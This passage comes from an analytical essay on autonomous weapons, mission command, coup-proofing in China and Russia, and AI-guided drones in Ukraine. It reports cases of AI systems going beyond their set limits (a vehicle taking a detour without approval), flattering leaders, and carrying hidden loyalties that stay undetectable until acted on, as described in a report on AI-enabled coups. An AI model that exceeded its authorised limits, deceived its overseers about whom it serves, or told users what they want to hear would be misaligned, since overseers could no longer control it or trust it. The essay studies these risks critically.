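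Payne thinks that even a machine that understood its orders well would have trouble following a commander's intent, because commanders often discover what they want only as events unfold. "How hard should our machine fight, and for what end?" he asks. Suppose a commander orders a force at 09:00 to hold a ridge, and ceasefire talks begin at noon. A captain who hears about the talks may hesitate to shell the enemy's headquarters, but nothing in the morning's orders would make a machine hesitate. Payne was writing before language models could follow loosely worded instructions. These models make it easier to tell a machine what the commander wants, but orders given at 09:00 still can't include what the commander will want at noon.

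Officers had long complained about interference from distant headquarters, which they called the "long screwdriver". Payne doubts that it was as common as they said, because senior commanders have limited attention, and suspects that subordinates often held back for fear that someone was watching. He expects AI to move decisions back towards the fighting, but to machines that act too fast for senior commanders to control. He doesn't think leaders should refuse these machines, since their enemies would use them.

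Simonetti and Tripodi expect the opposite. In their view, automation will speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions become more centralised. Forces will be widely dispersed and have very little time to react, so leaders will prefer to keep decisions at the top. Leaders may also treat an AI adviser as an "oracle" and stop listening to their staffs. War fought by machines may look free of risk, which could tempt leaders to attack first. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that mission command would not survive, mainly because leaders would no longer feel the need to delegate.

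The two forecasts can be reconciled because they concern different decisions. Payne writes mostly about single attacks, and Simonetti and Tripodi about whether and how to fight. Leaders could gain more control over the campaign while machines take over the shooting, and the officers in between would lose authority to both. But a leader in the capital can't decide anything during a fight that lasts seconds either. Any central control over such a fight would have to come from decisions made beforehand, such as the machines' settings.

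Both forecasts are based on reasoning about future systems, not on evidence from a headquarters that used them. Human subordinates also misread a commander's intent, as General von Steinmetz did in 1870 when he attacked contrary to Moltke's plans. Even if machines were generally worse than people at interpreting intent, they could still be better than some generals.

### The strategic robot problem

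The political theorist Heather Roff thought that the debate about soldiers and civilians started too late, because somebody has to work out what is worth attacking before anyone fires. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), Roff argues that creating target lists is inherently strategic work, and that handing it to a machine would undermine the existing command structure and leave people with little to do.

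Her argument depends on how a target gets onto a list. In US practice, a commander sets objectives and gives guidance. The staff then looks for things whose loss would serve those objectives, investigates and ranks them, and matches them with weapons. The commander approves the result and assigns forces before a crew plans and carries out an attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise describes target selection as a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates.

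The law also makes this work depend on strategy. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Judging that advantage requires knowing the plan.

If a theatre commander orders an end to missile attacks on a port, the launchers are the obvious targets. Destroying a bridge on their route might stop the attacks for longer, but it would also cut off a town. A radar that helps to aim the missiles might also be part of the enemy's warning system against nuclear attack, and bombing it could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Attacking any of these targets would serve the order, but choosing among them means deciding how much hardship and danger the objective is worth, which is the commander's job.

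A machine that fires at a launcher on an approved list takes over the last step of this process, which a pilot or gun crew used to do. If it fires wrongly, it may kill people it should not have, but the mistake does not change the campaign's aims. A machine that writes the list can change the campaign even if it controls no weapons. Yet US policy would probably apply its stricter approval rules to the weapon that fires, and treat the machine that writes the list as a decision-support system because a person still approves the attacks.

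If an officer orders an autonomous weapon to search a marked area and attack any launcher of a certain type, the officer has chosen the class of target and the weapon finds the individual ones. If the order is to attack "anything that supports missile fire", the weapon has to decide whether that includes a bridge, and it becomes the machine Roff describes.

Commanders have always relied on other people to write their target lists, but they can ask a staff officer why a bridge is ranked above a depot, and the officer will know something of the politics. Freedman told the Lords committee that AI could help assemble the evidence on whether something is a legitimate target, a question that caused endless argument during the Kosovo war. He also worried about answers that nobody can trace because nobody knows how much weight the software gave each factor.

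Freedman holds that, in general, AI works best on narrow problems with plenty of reliable information. If so, software should be better at recognising a listed launcher than at deciding what belongs on the list. Freedman is concerned about whether the software's answers are right, but Roff's concern would remain even if they were, because the commander would still have stopped commanding.

### From human control to human command

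Campaigners and diplomats have discussed many of these worries under the heading of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 put into circulation in 2013. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues list four common elements that Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) identified in existing definitions:

- operators have the training and information to make informed decisions
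- they have the means to intervene, and enough time to do so
- the weapon is predictable and reliable
- somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Other versions are stricter or simpler. According to Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people involved in both choosing targets and applying force, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment.

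Hepworth and colleagues want to replace human control of autonomous systems with "meaningful human command", under which an officer would state the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine would work out how to carry it out. They think it makes little sense to buy an autonomous system and then have someone supervise it constantly. A constant link also gives the enemy something to attack, and waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. The chain of command already lets armies hold people responsible for actions they did not supervise.

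Devitt had earlier used the phrase "advance control directive" for a more limited idea. A commander would write down what a machine may do in a range of situations, much as people can write an advance care directive that says which treatments they would accept if they became too ill to decide. Devitt's idea is close to the argument from weapons control status. Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to interpret the commander's intent as well as obey a list of permissions.

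They compare their view of what machines can do with a 2020 assessment by the security analyst Robert Bunker:

| Principle of mission command | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| A shared grasp of the problem | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Acting on the commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Following orders that set a goal but not a method | In some contexts | Yes |
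| Using initiative without exceeding the intent | In some contexts | Yes, within limits |
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

The upgrades rest on a story in which an unmanned vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The officer chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send a message with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7%. The vehicle tries to send its message but has no signal, so it takes the detour without approval. The officer learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons. The story clearly illustrates what is meant by initiative, but its outcome is invented, so it is not evidence that a machine can exercise initiative.

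The ambulance example also shows why the proposal could loosen oversight. The vehicle went past its limit when nobody could stop it, and the officer gave permission afterwards, which is sensible for an ambulance. But a weapon allowed to attack only inside a marked area might detect what appears to be a launcher 300 metres outside it. If the weapon can't contact anyone and infers that the mission was meant to protect the port, it could attack before the officer reads its message, even if the supposed launcher is a truckload of drilling pipe. Hepworth and colleagues call the vehicle's response to the lost link a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy", but most people would expect a weapon's failsafe to reduce its autonomy.

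The "no" beside mutual trust makes the problem harder because, under the Australian doctrine from which Hepworth and colleagues take their definitions, initiative depends on trust between commanders and subordinates. An officer tolerates a captain who exceeds an order partly because the captain shares the officer's training and will have to explain the decision afterwards. If a machine cannot take part in that relationship, it is not obvious that it should have the same licence to exceed orders.

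Hepworth and colleagues could answer that "functional confidence" is enough, because the machine would act only within behaviour that engineers had tested and certified. They could also allow an ambulance, but not a weapon, to relax its limits. That seems the right rule for weapons, but each limit that a machine may never relax brings back some of the control that they wanted mission command to replace.

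### Which decision the conflict argument protects

Leaders who use an autonomous weapon still choose the objective, so the conflict argument doesn't apply to that decision. It applies only weakly to the decision to fire, which leaders had mostly delegated already. Under each set of US counterterrorism rules since 2013, somebody below the president decided when to fire at an approved person. A machine making that decision would replace a pilot or a drone crew. The exceptions are cases like the *Mayaguez* in 1975, when a pilot saw what might be Westerners on a fishing boat and asked Washington what to do. In such cases, a machine would need to detect that its orders didn't cover the situation and be able to ask a person for instructions.

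The conflict argument is strongest for the choice of targets, though not for every target. The US military has used weapons with some autonomous functions for eight decades, according to CNAS (2021). Commanders can accept a weapon like the CBU-105, whose munitions find vehicles on their own, because it rarely matters to them which tank in a column each munition hits. A leader who can describe the acceptable targets by type, place and time gives up little by letting a machine find them. A leader who fears disloyal officers more than faulty software may prefer the machine. Leaders have good reason to refuse when the weapon cannot distinguish between two targets but attacking them would have very different political consequences, as could have been the case with two tankers approaching Cuba in 1962.

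## Armies that distrust their own officers: China, Russia and the risk of coups, from 2015

Some rulers have more to fear from their own officers than from any foreign army. An autonomous weapon has no political ambitions, so such a ruler might accept its mistakes in return for its obedience. If so, the argument that centralised command conflicts with machine authority fails for some of the leaders who centralise command most. They keep decisions at the top because they distrust their subordinates, and machines would reduce the number of subordinates they need.

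Heather Roff, who had warned in 2014 about machines that write target lists, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that autonomous weapons would make dictators much less dependent on the people who carry out violence for them. Dictators have always needed such people, and have had to keep them content with money or status. A ruler could instead use autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity. Roff was writing about repression at home, and accepted that people might eventually rise up against it, but the same reasoning could apply to an army at war.

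### Coup-proofing

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that make it harder for an army to overthrow its ruler. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* describes how governments in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on people with special ties to the regime, created a second army alongside the regular one and set up internal security agencies. Anyone planning a coup then had to win over or defeat several forces that distrusted each other.

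*Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) reviews research finding that coup-proofing makes coups less likely but also makes armies much weaker. An officer who can move troops at short notice, get help from a neighbouring unit and act without permission is better able to win a battle, but also to seize the capital. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, rulers therefore limit communication between branches of the armed forces and promote officers for loyalty over merit. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was an extreme case. In Freedman's account, which Dempsey and colleagues discuss, junior officers were afraid to act without specific permission and passed "every issue, however minor" up the chain of command.

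*Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch, 2018) reports a laboratory game in which some players acted as leaders. They were more likely to choose loyal commanders, or to rotate commanders, when a commander could overthrow them than when they faced elections or no threat of removal, even though doing so made their forces less effective.

A ruling party can control its army and still let field commanders make many decisions. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2018) compares North and South Vietnam. South Vietnam's leaders feared coups and kept tight control of their officers. North Vietnam's Communist leaders had less to fear from their officers and let field commanders decide much more, although the party was present throughout the army. Talmadge concludes that the threats a regime faces explain the difference better than the degree of political intervention in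 the military does.

Rulers have also looked for technical substitutes for the fighting strength they give up to prevent coups. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders with coup-proofed armies respond to foreign threats by seeking allies or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons could be another substitute, since they would add firepower without adding officers who are used to acting alone.

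### The Communist Party and its commanders

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party. Political officers share authority with military commanders and watch them for deviations from party policy, according to T2COM's *PLAA Political Officers* (2025), a US Army publication. Since 2015 the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Air University's *The Human Dimension of the PLA* treats the slogan as a sign that the PLA doesn't trust its commanders to carry out mission command.

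Some Chinese military researchers want mission command because they expect fast-moving wars and floods of data to overwhelm headquarters. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), summarising their RAND report *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, describe three possible outcomes. The party might trust its officers with more authority; it might keep central control and accept slower decisions; or senior leaders might endorse delegation while mid-level commanders refuse to trust their subordinates. In the third case, senior commanders could bypass intermediate headquarters more often, a practice called "skip-echelon" command, while some units exceed their authority.

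Analysts disagree about how much initiative the PLA allows its officers. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, says that Chinese doctrine prescribes mission command but that Xi Jinping's concentration of power runs counter to it. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes a strict top-down structure with no room for flexible interpretation. *China's Command Revolution*, a dissertation, argues that the PLA can combine central control with initiative, within limits. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Military Times, in *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), that supporters of mission command would promise Beijing both delegated execution and party control "when it matters".

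Xi has removed most of the army's top leadership. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that this left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with two of its seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim sees the purges and the army's growing interest in AI as parts of the same problem of how Xi can control an army whose competence he doubts.

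### What Chinese sources say about AI in command

China's official statements leave little room for machine authority. Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions, and the principle that "the Party commands the gun" reserves command of the armed forces for the Central Military Commission. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that Chinese researchers have built an AI commander with supreme authority over all branches of the PLA, but only in computer war games. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war that makes wide use of AI.

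Outsiders therefore study the commission's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so relative to that total the increase was only from about 5% to 6%. Because the newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, Lim's phrase counts are good evidence of the official line, but they can't show what officers believe.

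Individual contributors to the newspaper have gone further. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 of the newspaper's 2023 articles on military theory, 132 of them on military AI. Some writers expected AI first to help commanders think, then to draft whole operational plans, and finally to dominate battlefield decisions. Others thought humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future. One writer warned against separating weapons completely from human control. The hopeful articles mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, and they don't commit the party to giving it authority.

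In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne systems at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to help commanders allocate resources, set objectives and choose targets. Probasco and colleagues point out that such systems can centralise command. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, which suggests they were for experiments. The public records leave out classified projects.

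These records don't show why the army wants the software. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to make up for weak, inexperienced officers. The distrust it describes is mostly about skill. A leader who thinks his officers are loyal but unskilled needs to get them better advice, whereas he would need to take decisions away from them if he thought they were disloyal.

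Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership "could seek" AI command to overcome potential disloyalty. A US Army report quoted by Warrior Maven says that Chinese leaders want to remove individual soldiers from decisions as far as possible because they worry about corruption in the lower ranks. Both are foreign assessments. Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with machines, though an article proposing it on the grounds that officers were disloyal would be hard to publish there.

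### Reasons for the party to distrust machines

Chinese specialists also doubt that the machines would obey reliably. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Their authors worried about hacking, lost communications and untrustworthy systems that might attack friendly forces or escalate a war. Censorship probably kept some criticism out, so the real doubts may be greater. Takagi found warnings in *PLA Daily* that military operations could outpace political decision-makers and let a crisis escalate unchecked. The party would then lose control of the war even if no officer had disobeyed.

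AI advisers can also tell leaders what they want to hear. The South China Morning Post's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy on battlefield* describes a *PLA Daily* article warning that AI trained on human feedback may reinforce its users' prejudices and support choices they have already made. A leader who turns to AI because his generals flatter him could have the same problem with the software.

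False reports from generals may also corrupt the software. Lim argues that officers who have seen their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that decision-support systems will take in the false reports. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim found that *PLA Daily* discussed both faulty AI data and false reporting, but found no article connecting the purges to data quality.

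Software that works from radar or camera data is much less exposed to this problem. If Lim is right, distrust of officers would do more damage to AI that advises on whether to fight than to AI that recognises ships. The argument is plausible, but nobody outside the PLA has measured how accurate its readiness data are.

Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that the party's practice of making political commissars equal to commanders "may hinder rapid AI decision making". A weapon authorised to attack without human approval would avoid this delay, but no commissar could review the attack beforehand.

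### Russia's army and the Wagner mutiny

Vladimir Putin planned the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle, and many commanders learned of it only days or hours beforehand. Dempsey and colleagues report that Freedman sees faults in Russia's operations in Chechnya and Ukraine similar to those of Saddam's army. When the plan failed, junior leaders often waited for orders. Senior officers went forward to sort out problems themselves, and Ukrainian forces killed several generals in the first months. In May 2022 Western officials said that Putin was helping to make decisions that would normally fall to a colonel or brigadier. A long tradition of centralised command and the need for secrecy may explain this as much as fear of a coup does.

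Putin also had forces outside the regular army. In 2016 he created a National Guard, led by his former chief bodyguard, that answers directly to him. He later let Wagner, a private military company, recruit thousands of prisoners and fight in Ukraine with more freedom than army units had. In June 2023 its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned his men against the heads of the defence ministry. They occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and shot down several aircraft, and a column came within about 200 km of Moscow before Prigozhin called off the mutiny. The episode gave Putin a reason to want armed forces that no subordinate could turn against him.

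There is no public evidence that Russia has adopted autonomous weapons because it distrusts its officers. Its National Defence Management Centre, which opened in Moscow in December 2014, uses software to collect reports and help senior officers direct operations, but does not replace their command. Russian diplomats have accepted that autonomous weapons need human control but want each state to decide how to exercise it. Even Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, left the launch to a crew, according to Valery Yarynich, who worked on it.

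Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets with an onboard computer. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't establish how much of this capability Russian commanders allow the drone to use. The need to operate under jamming would be reason enough to build such a drone, even if Russia trusted its officers.

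Rulers' past efforts to coup-proof their armies are well documented, but the idea that they will prefer machines for the same reason still rests on theory and on outsiders' readings of Chinese texts. No government is known to have replaced officers it distrusted with autonomous weapons.

### When soldiers refuse

An army that cannot disobey would protect a ruler from a coup, but it would also remove a limit on what the ruler can order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led his army into the city, soldiers killed at least hundreds of people, and a court martial later sent Xu to prison. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.

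Officers who refuse to join a coup can stop it only if the plotters can't find enough others to carry out their orders. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines under a single controller replace 15 of the units, the plot needs only six people, the five remaining commanders and the controller, and the chance rises to 0.9⁶, or 53%. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so their choices are not independent, but the plotters still have fewer people to persuade.

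In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend this argument beyond armies. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and that AI could do much of that work for one person or a small group. The report focuses on future AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

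In the simplest case, a head of state openly makes an AI workforce loyal to himself or herself. A small group might instead keep the most powerful AI for its own use. Davidson and colleagues also describe hidden loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve its official users but secretly serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. This would be a serious problem for a ruler trying to prevent coups, because security agencies know how to watch a general's meetings and phone calls, but an AI system might show no sign of a hidden loyalty until it acted on it.

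The report by Davidson and colleagues recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most advanced systems. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would work partly like keeping a parallel army, since a plotter who controlled one system would still face the others. A ruler who wants every machine to obey him has little reason to accept safeguards that would also restrain him.

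### Maintainers, hackers and unlawful orders

A ruler who relied on machines would still need people to repair, arm and program them. But a reader who commented on Roff's article pointed out that a regime could gain a lot from partial automation. Remote operators would be fewer than soldiers, would leave digital records and could work in a handful of buildings. A few armed loyalists could then control many unarmed operators. Technicians could still strike or sabotage the machines, but they would find it harder than soldiers would to take over a city.

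An attacker who breaks into the control system might gain the whole force, whereas a disloyal colonel usually commands only one regiment. A coup-maker would face a related danger from highly capable AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand that power over when few people were in a position to control it.

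Engineers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders. The French army changed its rules for human soldiers on this in 1966. Its earlier code, as Dempsey and colleagues quote it, allowed a subordinate to protest only after obeying. The new version required soldiers to protest orders they believed were illegal.

A similar rule for machines requires somebody to decide what is unlawful. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders armed drones to surround parliament, and parliament votes that the emergency is illegal. If the president can rewrite the drones' rules, those rules offer no protection. If the manufacturer wrote rules that nobody else can change, a company can overrule an elected government. The US demand that military AI answer to the chain of command addresses the danger of a company overruling the government more than the danger of a president rewriting the rules.

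The designers could require a court to approve any deployment against civilians at home. Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, this safeguard would sometimes block a valid order in an emergency. Soldiers sent to surround a parliament would also have to judge whether the order was lawful. Many would judge badly, but they would not all judge alike, so a president could not be sure beforehand how many would obey. If drones all ran the same software, the president could test beforehand whether they would obey.

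## Ukraine: what happens when the link to headquarters is jammed, from 2022

About an hour before Russian troops invaded on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. Within days Ukraine began to receive terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, Ukraine's drone commander said it was down along the entire front.

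Such failures were serious but rare. The radio link between a drone and its pilot, a few kilometres long, broke every day. When a jammer cuts that link, the pilot can usually still talk to headquarters but can't control the drone.

### How a jammer cuts the link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits strong noise on the frequencies that carry the commands or the video.

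A jammer close to the drone has an advantage over a distant pilot, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 250 m from it, and both transmit with equal power on the same frequency. The noise then reaches the drone (10,000 ÷ 250)², or 1,600, times stronger than the pilot's commands. But a good receiver can pick out a signal weaker than the noise, and a jammer has to spread its power over many frequencies, so the pilot often keeps control until the drone is close to its target.

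Russian units use portable jammers to protect the area within about 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment, and larger ones to disrupt much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends, even without jamming.

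### Finishing an attack without the pilot

Terminal guidance lets a drone complete the last part of an attack by itself. It works in four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen, ideally before the drone comes within the jammer's reach.
3. A small computer on the drone tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it.
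4. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying and hits the object it was tracking.

In a November 2025 Reuters report by Pavlov and Hunder, a pilot with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away without this help.

The pilot can call off the attack only while the link works. If the link fails as soon as the pilot marks the target, the time without human control depends on the distance. One Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, covers the last 400 to 500 m, according to The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS found that other systems could recognise targets from about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At an assumed speed of 90 km/h, the times are:

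| Distance at which the link fails | Time to impact |
|---|---|
| 250 m | 10 seconds |
| 500 m | 20 seconds |
| 1 km | 40 seconds |
| 2 km | 80 seconds |

Better guidance lengthens the time during which a mistake can't be reversed, even though the pilot still chooses every target. Ten seconds is shorter than the flight of many artillery shells, which nobody can recall either, but in 80 seconds a bus could pull up beside the target.

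### Hit rates and numbers

Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, according to a 2025 Euromaidan Press summary of a Forbes article. The available hit rates come from officials, pilots and companies that sell guidance systems. The earliest, published by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024, came from a Ukrainian official who had spoken to Reuters that July.

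| Drones | Share that hit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV units, without terminal guidance | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | Official, July 2024 (The Christian Science Monitor) |
| Most small, cheap FPVs, without terminal guidance | 10–15%; 30–50% for the best pilots | Front-line operators, March 2025 (CSIS) |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Interviews, March 2025 (CSIS) |
| With AI guidance | 80% | Developers, March 2025 (Euromaidan Press) |

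Resistance to jamming can explain only part of the improvement. If jamming stops half of all drones, removing it would raise a 15% hit rate to only 30%. To reach 75%, guidance must also make up for unskilled pilots, blocked signals and video that arrives two or three seconds late, which CSIS lists as common causes of failure. The higher figures may also come from easier missions. The commander of a National Guard drone unit who tested AI guidance in the field reported mixed results. CSIS counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point.

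Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). They probably did not reach that number. In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder described dozens of systems, some installed in thousands of drones. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPVs to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

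### Drones that choose for themselves

A drone with terminal guidance follows an object that a pilot has marked. A drone that finds its own targets compares its camera images with categories it was trained to recognise, such as "truck" or "fuel tank", and attacks an object that matches.

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there, probably propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing three civilians.

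Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the Ukrainian investigators' evidence that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that killed the three civilians was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it had used to navigate and the code that showed what it had been trained to attack.

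The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering the drone. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's long-range Geran drones can also navigate by stored images, which can guide a drone to a point fixed before launch. The evidence that this drone chose a target is its code, which Ukrainian officials described but did not publish. Reporters saw two other drones of the same kind, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained an Nvidia computer.

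Even if the investigators are right, the drone's choice was narrow, because people had already decided to attack the civilian petrol station. A person similarly picks the group of vehicles for a CBU-105 bomb, which US policy treats as semi-autonomous. The three people died because the drone flew into a wall, so the attack is weak evidence of how well the software recognised targets.

An earlier Ukrainian test gave the machine more freedom. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes a test two years before, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* adds that ten quadcopters flew near Bakhmut with no link to an operator, and that piloted drones sent in afterwards showed that the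 quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. The test closely matches the unsupervised weapon in the truck example, but the only evidence is one participant's account.

Mykhailo Fedorov gave a third account in July 2026, just after losing his post as defence minister. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), he says that Ukraine had used strikes in occupied Crimea to test a drone that chose its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. By late 2026, then, both armies were using terminal guidance routinely, while the evidence for drones that choose their own targets came mainly from tests.

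### Who makes the final decision?

Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times interviewed for a 2026 article said that a person makes the final decision to strike. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of the companies, Aero Center, said that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator's command", to protect civilians. Defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media, though Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons.

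Fedorov's account is hard to reconcile with those rules unless they exempt tests. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade also said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could recognise, lock on to and strike a target with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Even if they can, the brigade may still have a person approve every strike.

The software is also doing more of the targeting in attacks that a pilot approves. Mex told Reuters that his guidance system could now recognise cars and motorcycles. If he places the marker roughly, from 2 or 3 km away, the system moves it onto the car. This corrects his aim when there is only one car on the road, but if two are close together, the software might select the wrong one, and he could not correct it if the link then failed.

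Matviyuk gives a practical reason for keeping the operator: automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it would work well in a large offensive against exposed targets, and his company wants to reduce the operator's role. If other manufacturers think the same way, they may keep their promise of human control only until target recognition improves.

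### Fibre-optic cable and other ways to keep the link

An army can also protect the link rather than do without it. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video as light. Radio jamming can't interfere with it, hills don't block it, and the drone gives off no control signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second.

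Russian forces began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The spool of cable leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable's length also limits the drone's range, and it can snag or break. By contrast, terminal guidance needs only a small computer and lets the drone fly wherever its battery allows.

Better radios also help. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, which Russian jammers easily disrupted. It then developed a model that resists jamming. A relay drone flying high behind the front can pass signals over a hill. None of these methods gives the machine any part in choosing the target.

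Until the war in Ukraine, it was hard to tell whether armies had built so few autonomous weapons because leaders wanted to keep the decision to use force or because their communication links worked well enough that they didn't need such weapons. When jamming began to disrupt those links, both armies mostly bought equipment that let the pilot keep choosing the target. Those purchases are equally consistent with reluctance to give up the decision and with poor software. CSIS considers immature technology the main reason fully autonomous weapons were not in regular use by early 2025.

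Armies would have reasons to want drones that choose their own targets even if nobody could jam a radio. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and both sides hunt drone pilots. A cable protects the link, but each drone still needs its own pilot, close enough to the front for the enemy to attack. A drone that chooses its own target removes the pilot from danger.

### Headquarters sees more

While jammers were cutting the links between pilots and their drones, Ukraine was giving its commanders a closer view of small units. Delta, the defence ministry's digital command system, puts reports from many sources on a shared map and lets units share drone video. CSIS found that military authorities increasingly required new drones and sensors to connect to such systems. Officers in a command post can watch live video of a few soldiers in a trench and direct them by radio.

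Strikes are easier to count as well. Under a programme that began in 2024, drone units upload video of their hits, officials check it, and the units earn points to spend on equipment in an online shop. The points also give officials in Kyiv some influence over which targets pilots choose. When officials raise the reward for killing infantry, pilots have a reason to look for infantry, although nobody in Kyiv approves the individual attacks. Fedorov told Kramer in July 2026 that drones caused about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. He had championed drones as minister, so he had an interest in a high figure.

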